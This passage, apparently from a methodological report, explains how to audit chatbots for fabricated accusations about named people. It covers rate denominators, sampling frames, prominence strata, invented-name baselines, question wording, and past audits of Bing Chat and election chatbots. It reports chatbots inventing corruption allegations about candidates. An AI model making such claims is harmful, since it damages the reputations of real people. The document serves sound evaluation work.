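The rate also depends on what the auditor divides by. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about 2,000 people, ten times each. The chatbot abstains in 14,000 of the 20,000 answers, and 60 of the other 6,000 contain a fabricated harmful claim. Those 60 answers are all about the same 12 people. The rate could then be reported as 0.3% of all answers, 1% of the answers in which the chatbot didn't abstain, or 0.6% of the people.

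| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-answer rate | 60 / 20,000 | 0.3% | If someone asks about a person on the list, how often does the answer contain a false accusation? |
| Rate among substantive answers | 60 / 6,000 | 1% | When the chatbot does write about a person on the list, how often does it make one? |
| Per-person rate | 12 / 2,000 | 0.6% | What share of the people on the list did it falsely accuse at least once in ten answers? |

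Each answer with an accusation counts once here, even if it contains several. The margins of error on all three rates are wide because only 12 people account for all the accusations.

The first two rates can change independently. Suppose a new version of the chatbot abstains less and gives 12,000 substantive answers, 1 percent of which still contain a false accusation. That makes 120 accusing answers, so the per-answer rate doubles to 0.6 percent although the chatbot is no less accurate when it answers. A company can lower the per-answer rate by making its chatbot decline more often. This protects people from false accusations, but it also stops the chatbot from giving true information about them. Publishing the number of abstentions lets readers see which change took place.

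The per-person rate depends on how the accusations are spread. Here the 12 people were accused in an average of five of their ten answers, while the other 1,988 were not accused in any. If the same 60 answers had been about 60 different people, the first two rates would be unchanged, but the per-person rate would be 3 percent. Because the accusations are concentrated on 12 people, a company could block those names, as OpenAI appears to have done with Turley's, and bring all three rates to zero on this list without making anyone outside it safer.

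The per-person rate also rises with the number of repetitions, so it means little unless the auditor states that number. If each answer about someone has a probability p of containing an accusation, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one in n answers is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a 2 percent chance of containing the claim being counted, the chance that at least one answer contains it is 18 percent in ten answers and 87 percent in a hundred. An audit with a hundred repetitions would therefore report a much higher per-person rate than one with ten, even if both tested the same product on the same people.

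### Weighting by how often people ask

All three rates treat the 2,000 people alike, but users ask far more often about some people than about others. To estimate what share of the answers users actually receive contain a false accusation, the auditor weights each person's rate by their share of the questions:

usage-weighted rate = Σ wᵢ · rᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of all questions that are about person i, and rᵢ is the share of answers about that person that contain a fabricated harmful claim.

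Suppose 20 celebrities on the list, none among the 12, attract 90 percent of the questions, and the other 1,980 people share the rest equally. The weighted rate is then about 0.03 percent, or one answer in 3,300, which is a tenth of the unweighted per-answer rate. Now suppose one of the 12 gets into the news and attracts 5 percent of all questions. If half the answers about that person contain an accusation, they alone add 2.5 percentage points to the rate.

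The weighted rate is right for estimating how many false accusations a product spreads, but it is a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary person. The 12 people in the first example are as badly off as before, even though the weighted rate looks reassuring. Outside auditors also rarely know the weights. They could use page views or search volumes instead, but people may ask a chatbot about a neighbour or a job applicant whose page nobody visits.

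Companies have the records to do better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model before release, reports factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of factual claims with a minor or major error was 26 percent lower for gpt-5-main than for the older GPT-4o, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 44 percent lower. Because the two figures differ in both the unit counted and the severity of the errors, they can't show which of these explains the gap between them. Neither figure separates statements about people from other statements.

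### What developers have published

OpenAI has tested some models on PersonQA, its set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reports error rates of 16 percent for the older model o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini. o3 had about twice o1's error rate, but it also gave more correct answers, 59 percent against 47. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong, and that smaller models such as o4-mini know less and tend to make more things up.

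The PersonQA results did not include an abstention rate. If both published figures are shares of all questions, the remainder is the share the model left unanswered, and we can calculate how often each model was wrong when it answered. The table shows these calculations for PersonQA and for the two models that OpenAI later compared on SimpleQA's short factual questions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
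|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

Among the questions each model answered, o3 was wrong about 1.4 times as often as o1, not twice as often. On SimpleQA, errors fell by about two thirds as a share of all questions, but by less than a third as a share of questions answered, because the newer model abstained so often. Someone worried about false statements reaching readers would look at the share of all questions, while someone deciding how far to trust an answer would look at the share of questions answered.

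The reported error rate can change even for a single model and test. OpenAI reported o4-mini's SimpleQA error rate as 79 percent in April 2025 and 75 percent that August. The company warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch.

These tests count any wrong fact as an error. PersonQA would count a wrong birthday and an invented conviction equally, so o3's 33 percent error rate doesn't show how often it accused people of crimes. The two rates also have no fixed ratio, since a developer could halve a model's errors about birthdays without changing how often it accuses people. The questions also cover facts on the public record, while many people a chatbot might accuse have almost no public record.

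FActScore, a public test that OpenAI also used for GPT-5, is closer to an audit of named people because the model has to write whole biographies. OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each response, check them on the web, and label each one true, false or unsure. Across FActScore and two sets of questions on other topics, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. But the biographies were of notable people, and the published rate combined all false claims, whether damaging or not. An auditor could use the same procedure and also check whether each false claim is damaging.

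More recent system cards contain less about people. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hallucination section has a single test, based on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. It warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so ordinary users would see different rates. OpenAI lists the same single test in two documents from October 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has headings for factual errors, factual errors in several languages and questions with false premises, but none for errors about people. Some of the factual questions may well concern people, but a combined score can't show how the model did on those.

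A reported rate is of little use without the counts behind it. When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent in its blog post, changed it to 2 percent within hours, and later changed it back. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and test run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card omitted the number of test items in the company's internal hallucination benchmark. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of the change from 4.2 to 2 percent could be chance.

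## Choosing whose names to test

A rate of false accusations describes only the people on the list the auditor draws names from, called the sampling frame. A chatbot that never invents a crime about a senator may still invent one about a dentist, and an audit of senators would miss it. If everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of selection, the draw is a probability sample, and the auditor can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the rate for the whole list. Latanya Sweeney found her names by searching the web for first names and degrees, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in her study. Not knowing this matters less for comparing two groups than for estimating how common false accusations are.

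### Five possible sampling frames

| Frame | Who is missing | Facts that come with the names | Whom the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and Wikidata (its database of structured facts) | Nearly all private people | Birth date, occupation, education and offices held, often with references | People with an article or entry |
| Candidate lists | Anyone who did not stand | Party, constituency and result | Candidates in that election |
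| Professional registers | People in unregulated jobs, and often those who have left the profession | Qualifications, licence status and some disciplinary decisions | Registered members of that profession |
| Voter files | Non-citizens, children and unregistered adults | Name, address and often age | Registered voters in that place |
| Recruited volunteers | Anyone who did not hear of the study or did not want to join | Whatever volunteers will disclose about themselves | Strictly, only the volunteers |

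Researchers often use Wikipedia because it is free and comes with facts to check answers against, but two samples from it can contain very different people. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) took the 1,000 most-viewed English articles about people and removed five that were not about individuals. Of the remaining 995 people, 382 work in film and television and 229 in sport, so the results apply to celebrities. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) drew article titles at random, on any subject, then dropped articles under 2,000 characters, subjects with fewer than ten statements on Wikidata, and names that a language model rated as ambiguous. These filters make answers easier to verify, but in an audit of accusations they would also remove people with a thin public record and people who share a name, who may be the ones at greatest risk.

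A Wikipedia article can't show that an accusation is false, because it may omit a real conviction. Searching more widely helps, but it can still miss information. Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 20 web documents for each subject and estimated that these held 55 percent of the information in a set of 50 documents and 41 percent of the information in a set of 200.

Lists of election candidates include people no encyclopedia would cover. A local election can put a former minister and a first-time candidate on the same list, and an election authority decides who is on it, rather than an editor judging who is notable. But opponents and newspapers make real accusations during a campaign, so the auditor has more to check. The amount written about a candidate can also change within weeks.

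Professional registers are the most useful source of names for testing claims of misconduct. If a chatbot says that a nurse lost her licence, the auditor can check her entry. A clean entry is weaker evidence against other accusations, because a regulator may not publish a fraud conviction unrelated to nursing and may remove sanctions after some years.

Voter files, which US states compile, come closest to a list of ordinary adults. Many states restrict who may obtain them and for what purpose, and some bar people with felony convictions from voting, so their files omit these people. The files also contain almost no information about anyone's life. If a chatbot accuses a Mary Johnson of Ohio of theft, the auditor may not be able to tell which Mary Johnson the claim is about. In an audit of voters, the chatbot would probably decline to answer most questions, but the audit could show how often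 it writes about ordinary people at all.

Volunteers can consent to the test and, unlike people drawn from any other sampling frame, can say immediately whether they have ever faced a criminal charge. But people with something to hide are likely to stay away, and those who join may be unusually interested in AI or relaxed about privacy.

With any of these frames, the auditor usually has to add a detail to the name, such as "a cardiologist in Leeds", so that the question is about only one person. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, warn that such details can also steer a model towards stereotypes. Adding the same kind of detail to every name at least keeps this effect similar across the sample.

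### Sampling by prominence and weighting the results

Most people on a professional register have little written about them, so a simple random sample of doctors would contain hardly any who appear regularly in the news. The auditor could not then tell whether prominence affects the risk. The usual solution is to divide the list by prominence into groups, called strata, and draw a fixed number of people from each.

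The auditor needs a measure of prominence. Researchers often use Wikipedia page views, but their cut-offs vary. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) sampled 90 subjects of all kinds from Chinese Wikipedia, with equal numbers from three groups: under 1,000 views a month, 1,000 to 100,000, and over 100,000. Wang and Song split their celebrities into thirds by page views, but even the bottom third were among the 1,000 most viewed people on English Wikipedia. Auditors should therefore publish their cut-offs so that readers know what "low prominence" means.

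Page views measure readers' curiosity rather than how much text about a person a model was trained on. A minor actor who dies in a scandal may get a million views in a week. *KGHaluBench* (2026) therefore combines page views with the length of the page, the number of references, and the links and database entries that point to the subject. None of these measures exists for someone without an article. For doctors or local candidates, the auditor could count news articles that mention both the name and the profession. The date of the coverage also matters. A model that answers from its training alone may have no information about someone who became famous last month, but a product that searches the web will find plenty.

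Suppose a register lists 100,000 doctors in three strata of different sizes, and an auditor tests 200 doctors from each stratum, asking about each doctor ten times. Drawing equal numbers from unequal strata distorts the overall rate, so the auditor has to weight each stratum's results by its share of the register.

| Stratum | Doctors on the register | Tested | Falsely accused at least once | Doctors each tested person represents | Estimated number accused |
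|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little coverage | 90,000 | 200 | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| Some coverage | 9,000 | 200 | 8 | 45 | 360 |
| Wide coverage | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 11 | | 820 |

The chatbot falsely accused 11 of the 600 doctors tested, or 1.8 percent. But the sample contains far too many prominent doctors. The correct estimate for the register multiplies the rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of the list:

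register rate = Σ Wₕ · pₕ = 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.82%

Here Wₕ is the share of all doctors who belong to stratum h, and pₕ is the share of tested doctors in that stratum whom the chatbot accused. The weights are based on the number of doctors in each stratum, not on how often users ask about them.

Oversampling also makes the overall estimate in this example very sensitive to individual results. One accused doctor in the first stratum accounts for more than half of the estimated 820. The estimated rate would fall to 0.37 percent without that accusation and rise to 1.27 percent with one more in the same stratum. An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should test more people with little coverage. Testing equal numbers from each stratum makes more sense for finding where the risk is concentrated.

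### Whether moderately known people are at greatest risk

In the example, the middle stratum has the highest rate. Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest a possible explanation. The model declined to discuss unknown names, but could make things up about names it recognised but knew little about.

The idea depends on the model answering more often, and a smaller share of its answers being false, when people are better known. Suppose a model answers 2 percent of questions about obscure people, and 5 percent of those answers contain a false accusation. For moderately known people the figures are 50 percent and 2 percent, and for celebrities they are 99 percent and 0.1 percent. The share of all questions that lead to a false accusation is then 0.1 percent for obscure people, 1 percent for moderately known people and 0.1 percent for celebrities. The middle group has the highest rate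 even though the model's answers about obscure people are the least reliable. If the same model never declined to answer, obscure people would be at greatest risk.

This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence is mixed. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on short questions drawn from 5,000 Wikipedia pages. They sorted the pages into ten groups of 500 by how closely links connect each page to the rest of Wikipedia, a rough measure of how often its subject appears in training text. Llama and Claude models declined more often when the subject was obscure, as the hypothesis requires. GPT-4o declined only 4 percent of questions and made more errors on obscure subjects, so there is less reason to expect a peak in the middle for that model.

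Other results suggest that errors fall steadily as prominence rises. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, about subjects with low, medium and high page views. In the lowest group, 5 percent of its answers were right, compared with 52 percent in the highest. But wrong answers based on a real association rose from 1 to 14 percent of all answers, while those unconnected with anything the model had learned about the subject fell from 94 to 34 percent.

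The second kind of error may be more relevant to accusations. ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Lemley and trade secrets, a subject he writes about, may be an example. A model needs some information about a person to make that mistake, so such accusations could be more common against people with some public record than against people with none.

HalluLens also contains a more direct test, but its result is unclear. It uses invented businesses and events set in places that books mention rarely, moderately often or very often, and counts how often models accept them as real. The paper says the rate was lowest for the middle group, then explains why models would hallucinate more there. These claims contradict each other, so the result doesn't support either side.

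None of these studies counted accusations or tested private people. An audit could do both, using at least three strata and preferably more, because a peak between two cut-offs is easy to miss. It should also publish abstentions for each stratum.

### People who share a famous name

Someone with no public record can still share a name with a celebrity. Wang and Song tested how this affects models' answers by writing short texts about an ordinary person, such as one who had recently joined a community choir, and inserting either a celebrity's name or an invented one. They asked three models to record the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only the text, which mentioned none of these. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one. Of the details it filled in without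 support from the text, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity.

None of the models made this mistake when the text stated facts that contradicted the celebrity's life. This suggests that including a clear detail in an audit question, such as a different occupation, may prevent some mix-ups, although the models were filling in labels rather than writing biographies. A choir singer who shares a name with a convicted actor might be confused with the actor even if nobody has written about the singer.

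Models do not always err toward the more famous name, however. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that roughly 40 to 70 percent of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. But in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models choosing between two scientists erred less often when the wrong one was more famous. One Claude setting was wrong in 17.4 percent of those cases and 34.2 percent of the others. That report attributes the errors to specific associations, such as those between a scientist and an institution or award, rather than to fame itself.

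It seems best for an audit to record shared names separately from prominence. Before asking any questions, the auditor can search for each name and note whether a better-known person shares it. Removing people who share a name with someone better known, as the ambiguity filter in *Beyond Questions* tends to do, would make the results easier to check, but the audit would miss one way that false accusations have arisen in real cases.

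### Invented names as a baseline

An auditor can also ask a model about invented people. The model can't have learned anything about them, so whatever it writes comes from the question, the name itself and its general expectations. If a chatbot accuses 2 percent of both invented and real cardiologists of wrongdoing, the accusations probably have little to do with what it has learned about the real ones. If the rate is much higher for real people, their names or records are probably contributing.

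HalluLens shows how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, although it does not include invented people. Bang and colleagues created 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real ones, and another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products with the help of language models. They asked the models about each name with prompts such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" and counted the answers that treated it as real. The table compares the average of the two tests with the same models' results on the Wikipedia questions, all of which had an answer.

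| Model | Treated an invented thing as real | Declined a question that had an answer | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 45% |
| Mistral Nemo | 83% | 1% | 76% |

These models are older, but comparing them is still useful for designing an audit. Llama 3.1 405B rarely treated an invented thing as real, but it also declined more than half of the questions it should have been able to answer. The Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines as real because they refused to discuss any medicine. A chatbot that refuses to discuss named individuals would do equally well on invented people, so an audit also needs to include real people with a public record.

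The rates also depended heavily on the kind of thing named. GPT-4o accepted 66 percent of the mixed species and medicine names and 19 percent of the invented businesses, events and products. Neither figure predicts how often it would accept an invented nurse.

Another problem with invented names is that they may belong to real people. Bang and colleagues could check a made-up species against a database of over 145,000 taxonomic records, but there is no complete public list of living people. Wang and Song rejected an invented name only if it belonged to someone in Wikidata with links to at least ten pages on Wikipedia and related sites, so a nurse or bus driver with the same name would pass unnoticed. Searching the web for each name reduces the risk but can't remove it, since many people have little or no presence online.

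A very unusual invented name is less likely to belong to someone, but a model may treat it differently from an ordinary name. HalluLens found that models often recognised their own inventions as unreal, so it had two models propose names and a third combine them. An auditor of accusations could use plausible names, discard any that a search finds, and treat the rest as names with no known owner. Because such a name may still belong to someone, the auditor shouldn't publish it next to the crime a chatbot attached to it.

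### WikiMem, a test of what models associate with a name

The most detailed work on what models associate with ordinary people's names began with a test of open models. Staufer (2025) ran this test in *What Should LLMs Forget?* to help people use their right to have personal data erased under European data protection law. People need to know whether a model has learned a fact about them before they can ask a company to remove it.

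The WikiMem dataset covers 243 attributes from Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. It contains more than 5,000 sentence templates, which Staufer calls canaries, such as "X was born in Y". The test fills in a person's name with the true value and then with 100 false ones. It scores each sentence by its negative log-likelihood (NLL) under the model, which is lower for more likely text.

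A likely sentence does not prove that the model knows the person, because a French-sounding name makes "French" likely for anyone. Staufer therefore compared each name with scrambled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The full formula also compares the name with the phrase "This person", but with the setting Staufer used, that part cancels out and leaves:

score of a value = average NLL with scrambled names − NLL with the real name

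If the true value gets the highest score, the test counts the fact as memorised for that sentence. Staufer drew 200 people from Wikidata, 100 with a high web presence and 100 with a low one, as measured by page views, article length and number of language editions. The test covered five basic attributes, such as occupation and birthplace, in 15 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average memorisation rate was 38.8 percent for the well-known group and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known one. In Mistral Small 24B, the test found no memorised attribute for 13 of the well-known people and 46 of the lesser-known ones.

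These rates are strict because a model scores higher for giving the true value consistently in all 11 phrasings. When a fact counted as memorised if any phrasing worked, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rose to more than 80 percent. Even the lesser-known people had a Wikidata entry, so WikiMem could not show what models associate with someone who has none.

### How Staufer and Morehouse tested commercial models

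*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) extended the test to commercial models and ordinary people. Companies such as OpenAI do not let outsiders score any sentence they like, so the researchers gave the models fragments to complete, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and told them to return only the corrected last word or words.

They selected 50 of the 243 attributes. For each attribute, they combined up to five phrasings with the first two letters of every true value and with 20 random two-letter beginnings, which makes 105 fragments for five phrasings and one true value. A program then ranked the completions by how often they appeared and, where the company disclosed it, by the probability the model assigned them. It also calculated a confidence score, which is high when the completions converge on one value, whether or not that value is correct.

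The researchers first compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names, which they made by recombining common first and last names and removing matches with real people. They tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A, and three small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Confidence was higher for famous people in all eight. The gap was smallest for Gemini and Llama. For Ministral 8B, the Mistral model, confidence fell almost to zero for invented names.

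Accuracy for famous people varied much more. Grok-3 scored 0.54, GPT-5 0.47 and Ministral 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's proposed values that were right with the share of true values it found. The models did well on gender, native language and date of birth, and badly on net worth and step-parents.

The models also repeated certain wrong answers with high confidence. Many gave "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person used, and "+1", the dialling code for the United States and Canada, as a phone number. Other defaults included "blonde" for hair colour and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. Average confidence was about 0.57 for the websites where a person had an account, but only about 2 percent of those values were right. Staufer and colleagues note that these defaults were most evident for invented names. If a model can repeatedly give the same wrong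 hand or phone code for one person, an auditor shouldn't assume that an accusation is true because it recurs.

### What GPT-4o associated with 303 volunteers

Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 adults in 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 105 were in a separate group of daily AI users. Participants entered their full names in a browser tool called LMP2, chose three of the 50 attributes, gave the true answers, and judged what GPT-4o produced.

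GPT-4o's top guess was right 45 percent of the time. For 11 attributes, it was right for at least 60 percent of the volunteers who chose them. These included sex or gender (94 percent), sexual orientation (about 83 percent), native language (about 77 percent), and eye and hair colour (both above 70 percent). Some of the 11 results are less reliable than others. Only three people checked awards received. Eight checked how many people they had killed, and GPT-4o was right for seven of them, probably because models usually answered zero to that question.

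A correct answer does not show that the model had learned anything about the volunteer, because most people are heterosexual and many names indicate gender. Accuracy was 50 percent among volunteers who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28 percent among those who did not. GPT-4o was also more accurate on attributes that volunteers had seen or put online (61 percent) than on the others (32 percent).

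Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because the model also did well for people with less common traits, such as blue eyes. But the method gave the model a hint, since five of the fragments for a volunteer with blue eyes ended in "bl", which fits few eye colours other than blue. If the completions of the 100 random fragments were scattered, those five could have affected the ranking. Repeating the test without the true letters would show how much.

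The volunteers mostly avoided the attributes closest to an accusation. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern. Yet only nine of the 303 volunteers checked medical conditions, three checked convictions and one checked places of detention. GPT-4o was right about one of the three convictions, but three cases are far too few to estimate its accuracy. An auditor testing for accusations would need to choose the questions and ask them about every volunteer.

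The volunteers were also younger than the general population, with an average age of 33, and more often male. Poland and Portugal were overrepresented, so the results don't give a rate for EU residents. They do show that people will check a model's output about themselves, and 72 percent of the volunteers wanted companies to erase or correct personal data that models generate about them.

The test's largest limitation for this kind of audit is its format. GPT-4o had to finish a sentence in a few words, and the prompt didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. The format also left no room for a biography, where the model might add a crime nobody had mentioned. A model that completes "convicted of fr" with "fraud" is responding to a prompt that already assumes a conviction, which is very different from accusing someone of fraud when a user asks who they are. The test also used the programming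 interface without web search, and Staufer and Morehouse state that it can't predict how often the same associations would appear in everyday use.

### The missing random sample of real people

No published audit appears to have drawn a probability sample of real people and counted the fabricated harmful claims about them. Staufer sampled real people at random from Wikidata, but tested only five basic attributes. Staufer and Morehouse included people outside Wikidata, but these were volunteers who chose what to check. *Apertus 1.5* reports a test of private people's names in five languages, in which answers that were not refusals carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. It does not report how the names were chosen, how many were tested or what share of answers failed.

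A professional register looks like the best place to start. It includes people with almost no public record and some who are well known, and provides at least one official source for checking claims of misconduct. With a medical register, for example, an auditor could draw equal numbers of doctors from several levels of prominence, mark those who share a name with someone better known, and add invented doctors as a baseline. The result would apply only to registered doctors in one country, but the auditor could calculate its margin of error.

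## Choosing the questions and the product to test

An open question such as "Who is Jane Roe?" and one that already contains an accusation, such as "Why did a patient sue Jane Roe?", can both lead to false claims, but probably at very different rates. The auditor therefore has to settle the wording before collecting any answers. The choice of product also matters, because the same model can answer differently on a company's website and through its API.

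### Four kinds of question

An auditor can order the questions from those that suggest nothing about the person to those that presuppose wrongdoing. In these examples, Jane Roe is an invented dentist whom nobody has sued.

| Kind of question | Example | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Who is Jane Roe?" | Only a name |
| Identifying | "Who is Jane Roe, the dentist in Leeds?" | A job and a town |
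| Controversy | "Has Jane Roe, the dentist in Leeds, been involved in any controversies?" | That there may be something bad to find |
| Leading | "Why did a former patient sue Jane Roe, the dentist in Leeds, in 2021?" | That a lawsuit exists |

The open question is the most neutral, but the chatbot may describe a different Jane Roe. The identifying question avoids most of that confusion without mentioning misconduct, so it is the best basis for a main rate. Employers, journalists and people looking for a dentist might well ask the controversy question. The leading question tests whether the model accepts a false premise.

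Answers to leading questions need their own labels: accepts the premise, rejects it, or does neither. "The court dismissed the claim in 2022" accepts that there was a lawsuit and adds an invented detail, even though it sounds favourable to the dentist. "I can't find any record of such a lawsuit" rejects the premise. An answer about how patients generally sue dentists does neither. A model that denied every lawsuit would get a perfect score on these questions, so the auditor should also ask about documented lawsuits against other people and count how often the model wrongly denies them.

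Eugene Volokh's question about law schools does not fit on this ladder because it asked for offenders without naming anyone. An auditor can ask such questions, but the names then come from the model, so the auditor cannot use the answers to calculate a rate for any group they have sampled.

### Why the rates must stay separate

If an auditor combines the answers to all four kinds of question, the result depends on how many of each kind the audit contains:

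pooled rate = Σ qₖ · rₖ

Here qₖ is the share of the audit's questions that are of kind k, and rₖ is the rate of false accusations in answers to those questions.

Suppose a chatbot makes a false accusation in 0.1 percent of its answers to open questions, 0.2 percent for identifying questions, 1 percent for controversy questions and 10 percent for leading questions. An audit with equal numbers of each would give a pooled rate of 2.8 percent. If 70 percent of the questions were open and the rest were split equally, the pooled rate would be 1.2 percent. Leading questions produce more than four fifths of the false accusations in both audits, so the pooled rate depends mostly on the share of leading questions the auditor chose to include.

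The harm also depends on the question. Someone who asks a leading question already suspects the dentist, and a false answer confirms the suspicion. But if a user only asks who she is, a false answer about a lawsuit introduces an accusation they would not otherwise have heard.

Pooling would make sense if qₖ were the share of kind k among real users' questions. Outside auditors don't know those shares, so they should publish the four rates separately and let readers combine them.

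### Wording the questions as users would

An auditor working alone tends to write complete, polite and unusually precise questions. AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, used a more careful procedure in their audit of Microsoft's Bing Chat, described in *Generative AI and elections* (2023). They wanted questions that voters in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse were likely to type, so they held a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers, computer scientists and local data journalists, drafted a list from it, and asked some of the participants for comments. Native speakers who knew the local politics then translated the questions from English.

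Experts can still only guess what voters ask. For questions about private people, an auditor could give volunteers a situation, such as choosing a dentist or checking a job applicant, and ask them to write down what they would type. Many would probably write fragments like "jane roe dentist leeds lawsuit". Someone who has heard of a lawsuit could type that, but so could someone checking whether there is one, so the auditor needs to decide in advance whether it counts as a controversy question or a leading one.

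Small changes in wording can make a question more likely to draw false claims. "What controversies has Jane Roe been involved in?" presupposes that there were some, while "Has she been involved in any?" does not. Asking for a fixed number is riskier still. Volokh asked for at least five examples, and a model that has only two true ones must either give fewer or invent the rest. Using several wordings of each kind and assigning them to subjects at random shows how much the rate of false claims depends on any one wording.

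An auditor shouldn't assume that a simple request for a biography produces false claims at the same rate as everyday use. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that gpt-5-thinking, with web browsing on, made false claims at a rate of 1.0 percent when it wrote biographies of notable people. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports a rate of 4.5 percent for the same model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The subjects and the grading also differed, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap.

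### The 2023 audit of Bing Chat

The Bing Chat audit is one of the few in which researchers asked a consumer chatbot about the conduct of named people, though it is now mainly of historical interest because the product ran on GPT-4 and has since become Copilot. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics collected answers from 21 August to 2 October 2023, before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. Some questions were about basics such as how to vote and what the polls showed. Others were about political topics, parties, individual candidates, or a scandal over an antisemitic leaflet that had become a main issue in Bavaria.

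The researchers wrote 3,515 prompts, counting each language version, and planned to run all of them. Bing kept interrupting their software with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, and its page layout kept changing, so they ran only 867 of the prompts, many of them repeatedly. They collected 5,759 conversations, each with one question and one answer. They labelled 1,374 of the answers by hand and found that 420 (31 percent) contained a factual error, 538 (39 percent) were evasive and 416 (30 percent) were accurate.

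The most serious errors were invented corruption allegations. One prompt asked Bing, in German, why there were corruption allegations against a named politician standing for election. Bing wrote that a lobby group for drug companies had allegedly paid one member of the Swiss parliament to support legalising cannabis products. It added an anonymous source, a firm denial and an unfinished parliamentary inquiry, and cited five web pages, including the politician's own site. It wrote that another candidate had sent the judiciary a letter falsely accusing a member of parliament over an illegal donation from a Libyan businessman.

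This prompt is a leading question because it presupposes that allegations exist. The researchers found that Bing responded to it with an invented controversy more often than not, but they did not publish a rate. Bing sometimes answered questions about controversies by saying it had found nothing relevant. When they repeated a prompt, Bing never invented the same story twice. That fits a model that makes up a new story to match the question, rather than one that has learned or found a particular falsehood.

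For measuring false accusations, the audit has several weaknesses:

- It counted every factual error. A wrong polling figure and an invented bribe both went into the 31 percent.
- A few general questions dominated the sample. The nine most frequent ones, which concerned matters like who was standing and how much parties were spending, account for 372 of the 1,374 labelled answers. None asked about a candidate's conduct.
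- Thirteen people shared the labelling, and a second person looked at an answer only when the first could not decide. There is therefore no measure of how often two people would have agreed.
- "Evasive" does not mean the same as abstaining. The category included answers that gave the information but warned that it might be incomplete.

The two organisations published their prompts and labels, so another researcher could pick out the questions about corruption and count the invented allegations, although the sample might be small.

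### Later election audits

AlgorithmWatch ran a larger audit in 2024 with the research company CASM Technology, before state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) reports that 512 prompts drew 107,021 answers from Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Software sent the prompts several times a day from 29 July to 12 August, so each prompt received an average of about 209 answers across all the models.

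The labels suited the problem better than those of the Bing audit. Besides "inaccurate", "incomplete", "biased" and "refusal", they included "harmful", for answers that damage someone's reputation through misleading or untrue statements. Marsh gives invented scandals as an example. But the category also covers damage to institutions and answers that encourage harmful acts, and Marsh does not report how many answers fell into it. With more than a hundred thousand answers, the study could have produced a useful rate of invented scandals about candidates, broken down by question and model.

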